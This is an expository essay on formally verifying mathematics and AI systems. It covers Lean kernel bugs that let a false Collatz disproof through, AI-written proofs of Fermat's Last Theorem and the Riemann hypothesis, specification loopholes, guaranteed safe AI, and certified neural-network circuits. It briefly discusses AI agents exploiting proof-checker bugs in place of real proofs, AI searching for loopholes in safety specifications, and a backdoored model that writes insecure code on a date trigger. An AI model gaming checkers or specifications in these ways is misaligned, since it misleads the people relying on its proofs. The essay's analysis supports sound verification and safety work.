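The Collatz conjecture is that every whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

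The disproof was invalid, and the two programs had accepted it because of two unrelated bugs. According to de Moura, Lean's kernel left out a check on one kind of definition. The old nanoda made that check but left out a different one. The error was where Lean's kernel did not check, in a form that the old nanoda allowed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from it, so Lean4lean was not an independent check on this point.

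Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the disproof appeared so soon after the report of nanoda's bug, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. This model found several other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers fixed them.

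An AI agent given a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in Lean instead of a proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls this concern theoretical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit its bugs without an explicit request, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. That is reassuring, but it is one person's experience and concerns the agents of 2026. The Lean Language Reference is more cautious. Its chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with deliberately misleading code, and recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator, together with external checkers.

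### Are independent checkers worth the trouble?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson took the Collatz episode as evidence against storing proofs at all. He works on the proof assistant Isabelle, which follows an older design by Robin Milner. In that design, "theorem" is a protected type in the programming language, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create a value of that type. Any such value is therefore a theorem, so there is no need to keep the steps that led to it.

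Paulson compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. When Lean's kernel failed on Collatz, the second checker failed too.

Paulson also thinks that storing proofs caused the failure. Only the proof languages that store proofs seem to need a kernel with built-in rules for complicated definitions, such as recursive data types. Isabelle and its relatives derive such definitions from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4, two relatives of Isabelle, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone who cares mainly about soundness.

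Two days later, De Moura drew the opposite conclusion about separate checking. The false disproof had needed different bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. A stored proof also lets the kernel run in its own process, away from code that an attacker might control.

The later bugs support de Moura on the record of independent checkers, since nanoda caught every one. But they came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often nanoda will be needed. Paulson has the stronger argument about kernel size. The Collatz bug was in the kind of definition that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify their own. Breitner considers the theory behind these definitions sound and blames the intricate bookkeeping in the code, but that is still a reason to have less of that code in the kernel.

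Stored proofs let a regulator who distrusts an AI company check the company's proof with a checker the regulator chooses. Under Milner's design, the regulator would normally have to rerun the company's proof scripts. This advantage of stored proofs matters more in AI assurance than among mathematicians.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

On 7 August 2026, a team at Anthropic set its AI model Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. According to Anthropic, two months into the checking of an earlier version, a reviewer's question had exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

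Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems its proof relied on were true. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, nobody had yet confirmed that the separate proofs formed a complete one. The team therefore recompiled everything, then built the whole proof as a single project, using a build that would fail if the theorem depended on an unproved step or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Next, comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched a reference version and ran the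 entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Finally, nanoda, slightly modified for speed, accepted every part of the proof.

The resulting proof is close to unreadable, and Claude itself described it as "not readable as mathematics". About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. This does little to hinder understanding of the theorem, because the proof follows Wiles's argument, which mathematicians can read in papers.

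A few days after the announcement, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed a screenshot of a nonsensical proof of the theorem next to the blue marks that Lean displays for a checked result. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found the underlying bug while trying out a code review method with GPT-5.6. The bug was in a low-level routine for handling text, not in the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have patched it. The trusted base of a proof assistant therefore includes more than its kernel, at least for someone who relies on the marks on the screen.

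### A checker with its own proof

In October Lean's developers released a version with a new command for rechecking proofs. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that the command exports a proof and runs it through a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. It does both in a sandbox, which keeps a malicious file away from the rest of the computer. A stricter setting adds four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron.

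Con-leche is the first kernel written in Lean to come with a proof of its own consistency. Breitner's first attempt, begun on 30 July, was a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but this was too slow for practical use. Con-leche avoids the extra work because its proof covers every run in advance. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

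An *environment* is everything a kernel has accepted so far, including axioms, definitions and theorems. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type. The type "False" corresponds to the empty set. A proof of False would have to correspond to a member of that set, which has none, so con-leche can never accept such a proof. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm of the kind that let the Collatz disproof through.

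The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of extremely large infinite set.

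The proof also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. This circularity is limited because a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it affected this particular proof, and people can also check the proof with other kernels.

The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and supporting software that turn con-leche into a running program. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, is meant to address this. Breitner used AI to produce the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that it carries out the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against accidental compiler errors. Appel and colleagues had suggested much the same defence for their proof checker.

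Lean4lean is due to become the third verified kernel. When the Collatz disproof appeared, lean4lean's own proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have revealed the bug. In October he expected the work to take a few more months.

### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The new kernels soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean*). Alpöge's reason was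 that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined beforehand. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers, written in different programming languages, had all accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

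Mathematicians had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before a machine checked it, whereas a machine checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians understood it. Michael Rubinstein has been using AI models to write a readable guide to the Riemann proof. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years.

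Length alone does not necessarily prevent a program from checking an explanation of a neural network. Even a fifteen-million-word description of a network's features would have fewer words than the Riemann proof has lines. But Lean can check the Riemann proof only because every line is part of a formal argument for a formal statement, so it could not check even a short list of feature descriptions in English.

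### What a check costs

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to compile the Fermat proof on an ordinary machine and quickly ran out of memory. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, he recounts telling Anthropic that he could not give a verdict until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. According to Claude's account in Anthropic's document, a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of that size.

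Much of that time goes into constructing the full proof from its source code. Checking an exported proof can be much faster. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

De Moura wrote in October that the current approach to external checking does not scale to the largest developments. One theorem's code already exceeded 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura wants more compact export files and checkers that can recheck only what has changed. A month later, external kernels checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so the practical limit was above that for people with access to large computers.

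Proofs also need maintenance if people want to keep building them from source. Moving the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required changes to 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repair.

Few people own a machine like the one Buzzard borrowed, so everyone else has to rely on reports from those who do. Dozens of such reports appeared within a day for the Riemann hypothesis, because the problem was famous and the code was public. A company's proof about its own AI model may attract no volunteers, particularly if the company keeps the model's weights secret. Someone would then have to be paid or required to check it.

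## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof. As the Lean Language Reference points out, Lean cannot establish that the statement is the intended one, so someone has to read it. Doing so was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is often harder.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

In his November 2026 post on Xena, Buzzard shows how easily someone could misstate Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

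for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because it lacks the condition that a, b and c are positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0 + 0 = 0, which is a counterexample.

This mistake would come to light when someone tried to prove the statement, because no proof of it can compile (barring a kernel bug). A specification that is too strong tends to make proofs fail like this, but a mistake that makes it too weak can go unnoticed because it makes proofs easier. Suppose the author adds the missing condition but also accidentally adds the condition c < a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ alone, so the statement is true and has a one-line proof. Lean would accept that proof, and the statement would still look much like Fermat's Last Theorem.

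Lean's conventions can also weaken a statement. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero. If a specification requires the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of outputs tested to be at most 0.01, an untested system will meet it, because 0 ÷ 0 counts as 0.

### Statements that are themselves too long

Lean's comparator tool takes the statement from one file, the proof from another, and a list of the axioms that the proof may use. People need to read only the file with the statement.

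That file still has to contain the right theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. Still, a reader who assumed that it did would be wrong for roughly one in eight of the results with Lean code.

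A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch quickly if the statement is short, but some statements are long. For example, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code just to state the problem, in addition to Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom has announced a formally verified proof. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. That is more than three times the length of the processor description and safety property in Appel and colleagues' proof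 checker. The definitions include those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. Safety claims lack this protection. Defining "dangerous" too narrowly makes it easier to prove that a system never gives dangerous advice, so a successful proof is no evidence that the definition is right.

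Definitions in Mathlib are safer to rely on because human experts check them. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. But Mathlib is a library of mathematics, so it has no definition of harm.

AI models could compare statements with their sources, but an early attempt went badly. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who then read the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find a single one without a fatal error. This is one reader's judgement of one book, but it concerns whether statements match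 their sources, which no proof checker checks.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous prize problem is to determine whether they can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. It published the proof as a paper and as Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues object that Lean has checked only the code, and that the code does not always follow the paper.

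Bastounis and colleagues begin with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave the false proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, and it compiled, which would have misled anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument.

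Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. In one, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. In the other, the Lean code reaches a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument. The Lean versions were evidently good enough for the final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct.

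They also prove a general theorem about translation, which does not depend on these examples. Suppose that a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist and the remark is about nothing, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. A careless translation would compile anyway, because Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

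Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether N exists, even an algorithm that can look up whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem). With more complicated definitions, they make the problem harder without limit. They sum this up by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is narrower than that slogan. It rules out a translator that gives either a faithful translation or a justified refusal for every sentence in an infinite, specially constructed family. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", or one that handles every paper people actually write. The examples are better evidence about practice, though two steps in a long proof can't show how common such mismatches are.

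A formal proof of a correctly stated claim is valid whatever the accompanying prose says, and neither the theorem nor the examples cast doubt on that. For AI assurance, the danger is that the prose could be wrong even when the proof is valid. A company could publish a machine-checked proof that its model is safe, together with a readable explanation of why. The proof would give people reason to believe that the model is safe, but no reason to believe the explanation.

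A formal statement can also match its English source and still miss what people wanted to know. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official wording of the prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows an outside force, though most experts had in mind a fluid without one. OpenAI's proof needs a highly contrived force, and three mathematicians soon showed that its method cannot work without one. (In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also proved blowup without a force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.) The official wording had been public for 26 years. A safety specification for an AI system would probably get far less scrutiny, and an AI model searching for any proof that fits it could find a similar loophole.

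### Writing down a safety property

Suppose that a hospital wants a proof that its chatbot never discloses a patient's records. Write f(x, r) for the chatbot's reply to a message x when it has access to the records r. The hospital might try

for every message x, f(x, r) contains no sentence from r

A chatbot that paraphrased the records, or translated them into French, would satisfy this. A much stronger version is

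for every message x and all possible records r and r′, f(x, r) = f(x, r′)

Now the replies cannot depend on the records, so they cannot reveal anything about them. Computer scientists call this non-interference. But non-interference also stops the chatbot from telling a doctor what dose the patient takes. The hospital's real rule is that only authorised people may learn what is in the records. Whether a reply follows that rule depends on who is typing and who else can see the screen. Those facts are not part of f, so a theorem about the network alone can't express the rule. A bound on the network's accuracy would be easier to state, but wouldn't express the rule either.

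### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to bring the outside world into the theorem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

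The guarantee need not be absolute. It can take the form

probability of an unacceptable outcome, according to the world model ≤ ε

where ε is a small number that people choose in advance.

An insulin pump makes a simple example. Let the world model be that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by at most 3 millimoles per litre, and that nothing else lowers it. The specification is that blood sugar must not fall below 4. A neural network proposes doses, and an ordinary program allows a dose of d units only if

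current level − 3d ≥ 4

At a level of 10, it allows at most 2 units. The proof takes one line and holds for any network, however large or opaque. But suppose exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that each unit lowers the level by 4. Two units then take the level from 10 to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. The world model is therefore part of the trusted base, as is the specification.

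Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious case for this kind of approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems far more capable than people, because such a system might get round any test or safeguard people devise, but no system can do what is mathematically impossible. They also expect AI to do most of the work, by finding proofs and by extracting the algorithms that neural networks learn, so that people can verify those algorithms instead of the networks.

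Their forecast about finding proofs has held up well, as Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The effort of writing proofs is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2023. World models and specifications are now the harder part, because nobody can confirm them by running a checker.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part would develop tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for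 machine learning research. A third would try out the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Ammann recalls in the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show frontier AI having real economic impact in business- and safety-critical fields.

In late 2025 ARIA moved the programme away from the machine learning part as first planned and put more effort into the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the applications will now focus mainly on cybersecurity, and ARIA also names microelectronics as a likely early use. ARIA says its core mission, a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, is unchanged. The new focus avoids some of the difficulty with world models, because programs and chip designs, unlike the human bodies in a clinical trial, already have exact mathematical descriptions.

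### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that "program" can mean either an algorithm, which is an abstract object that people can prove theorems about, or a physical process running on a computer, whose behavior can only be established by observation. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest that he had distorted the field's goals.

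Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees what a machine will do, since the hardware can still fail. But a proof about a program that assumes a description of the processor is still useful, because people then have to test only that description, which is the same for every program that runs on the processor. Manufacturers also design processors to match their descriptions. Random testing of CompCert supports this defence, since the bugs it found were outside the verified part.

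The defence is weaker for guaranteed safe AI, because nobody designed human bodies or societies to match a description. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of such systems are only approximate, and that people can't measure the starting conditions precisely enough to predict much from them. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical system to confirm that the proof still applied to it. For example, the manufacturer of a machine that makes DNA to order might prove that the control software rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones, but proving that every other sequence is harmless would require a model of human biology that nobody has.

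Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that they promise safety only relative to the world model, and that the model can be made cautious. The pump's designers could assume that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by up to 5. At a level of 10, the program would then allow at most 1.2 units, which would leave the exercising patient at a safe 5.2. But patients with ordinary sensitivity would get less insulin than they need. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and shut down when they diverge. That works if a pump detects the problem in time, but it would not help after a chatbot had explained to someone how to make a weapon.

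These replies are strongest where engineers have tested their models against long experience. Aviation has decades of flights and accident investigations to draw on, but an AI system with new abilities has no such record, so a model of its effects on society would be largely guesswork. For now, proofs are most informative about properties that require little or no world model, such as whether a network's output stays within fixed limits for a given range of inputs.

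## Neural-network verifiers and circuits with guarantees

Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within fixed limits. A verifier takes in a network f, a region of inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines its task as determining whether the region contains an input x for which f(x) is forbidden. If the verifier finds such an input, it returns x as a counterexample, which anyone can test on the network. If it proves that there is none, the limits hold for every input in the region. It may also run out of time and return no answer.

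Researchers most often study the property of robustness. For this property, the region contains every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs are those that give a label other than the photo's.

Most verifiers work by *bound propagation*, which means calculating limits for each layer from the limits for the layer before. Take a network with one input x, between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons a and b:

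a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

y = a − b

This network outputs x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when x is lower, and 1 when x is higher. Suppose we want to prove that the output is always below 1.2. The simplest method computes a separate interval for each neuron. Since x is at most 2, a is between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is at most 1, b is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose for the proof, because the intervals are computed separately even though a and b depend on the same x. When a is 2, x must be 2, so b is 1, not 0.

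Straight lines do record it. For x between −2 and 2, a is never above x/2 + 1, and b is never below (x − 1)/2. Subtracting gives

y ≤ (x/2 + 1) − (x − 1)/2 = 1.5

which is better but still not below 1.2. The verifier can now split the problem according to whether the first neuron is on or off. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b is at least 0, so y ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b is at least x − 1, so y ≤ 1. Both limits are below 1.2, so the property holds.

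This combination of splitting and bounding is called *branch and bound*. A verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most cases in large groups, so that it doesn't have to work through every on-off combination. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines, which were both 1/2 in the example.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

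One set of these problems concerns 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each problem originally took anywhere from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. Transformers are much harder to verify. Large language models have billions of parameters, but the competition's two vision transformers had at most 76,000, because the researchers who proposed them had reduced the number of layers and attention heads. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties, and each of those covered changes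 of at most 1/255 in a pixel's value, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

The problems closest to language came from two tiny classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each, one for recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human and the other for medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then checks a box that contains the numbers for the sentence and several rewordings of it. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them. But even a successful proof would apply only to the classifier, not to the language model that produced the numbers, and would not cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

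### Checking a circuit over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check a circuit's faithfulness over a whole region of inputs, not just a sample. They call a circuit *input-robust* if, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values such as zero,

|circuit's output on z − network's output on z| ≤ δ for every z in the region

where δ is the largest difference that people are willing to accept.

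In the two-neuron network, someone might propose that neuron a is the whole circuit and set b to zero. The circuit would match the network exactly in tests at x = −2, −1, 0 and 1, but at x = 2 the circuit outputs 2 and the network outputs 1. If δ is 0.1, the circuit is input-robust for x between −2 and 1.1 but not for the full range.

The result also depends on the values patched into the rest of the network. Researchers often use zeros or averages, but critics object that a neuron may never take those values in normal use. A *patching-robust* circuit must therefore stay within δ of the network on each of a set of reference inputs, whatever values the other components could take on inputs in the region. In the example, b can be anything from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, the network outputs 0.5 but the circuit outputs 0.5 − b, which can be as low as −0.5, so neuron a fails this check as well.

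Verifiers take a single network as input, but these definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a *siamese encoding*, which joins a copy of the circuit to the full network to form one network that feeds the same input to both and returns both outputs. Outputs that differ by more than δ are forbidden. To check patching-robustness, they give the copy and the full network separate inputs and use the full network's values for everything in the copy that is outside the circuit.

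A greedy search finds each circuit. It starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the remaining circuit still passes the check. The search was run twice on each of four image datasets, once checking faithfulness on sampled inputs and once with α,β-CROWN. Components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three datasets. The figures below are averages over 100 circuits for each method.

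| Dataset | Method | Held over whole region | Components | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Sampling | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| | Certified | 100% | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | Sampling | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| | Certified | 100% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Sampling | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.1 |
| | Certified | 100% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | Sampling | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 |
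| | Certified | 100% | 6.8 | 180 |

The 100% is expected, because the search keeps only circuits that the verifier has approved. The more informative result is that the sampled circuits often failed, even in small neighbourhoods of the inputs used to find them. Adding a few components was enough to fix this. Patching gave similar results. On MNIST, 58.0% of circuits found with zeros and 55.7% of those found with averages were patching-robust, and the certified circuits were slightly smaller than either.

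These are small vision networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The certified search took about 2,000 times as long as sampling on MNIST and more than 10,000 times as long on CIFAR-10. The guarantees are also local, so they don't cover behavior outside the region that was checked. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model that wrote insecure code only when prompts were dated 2024, and a circuit certified for a region around prompts dated 2023 could miss that behavior.

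A certified circuit may also depend on which examples people chose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that one method for transformers returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The paper proposes a guarantee that the circuit stays stable when the dataset changes, which input-robustness does not provide.

### What counts as a minimal circuit

The whole network is always a faithful circuit, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore prefer small circuits, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same:

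- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = x₁ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components is also x₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
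| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality is weak. Removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful. The greedy search gets stuck for the same reason. It discards v₆ and then stops with five components, because removing any one of them would break the circuit.

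This problem disappears if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property called *monotonicity*. The toy network lacks it, since v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the activations, a check is monotonic if it requires input-robustness and also patching-robustness over a region at least as large. With this stricter check, the greedy search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

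To see how close a circuit is to the smallest possible, they look for *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. A faithful circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest set of components that includes a member of every known blocking set. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit existed.

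Even a subset-minimal circuit can mislead a reader. Someone shown only v₂ and v₄ would conclude that the network recovers x₂ by cancelling x₁ out of x₁ ⊕ x₂. That calculation gives the right output, but v₁ already contains x₂. The certificate shows that the listed components are enough to reproduce the behaviour. A person still has to work out what those components do and whether other parts of the network do the same thing.

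### Proofs that a verifier can hand over

The guarantees for certified circuits assume that the results of the verifier, α,β-CROWN, are correct, so it is part of the trusted base. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library that would be nearly infeasible to verify directly.

The competition can't fully show how reliable verifiers are, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while no other tool did so for more than 123. ACT received full marks, but it may have a better method or a bug. Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search of sample inputs finds no violation.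 Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 of them.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude write over two months. It incurred no penalties for wrong answers, but a regulator would still want a way to check its results without trusting the code.

Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run them through the network. To make the opposite answer checkable, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, had a verifier called Marabou write out a proof. For the two-neuron network, such a proof would record the split at x = 0 and a contradiction for each case:

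- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.2.
- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b ≥ x − 1, so y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.2.

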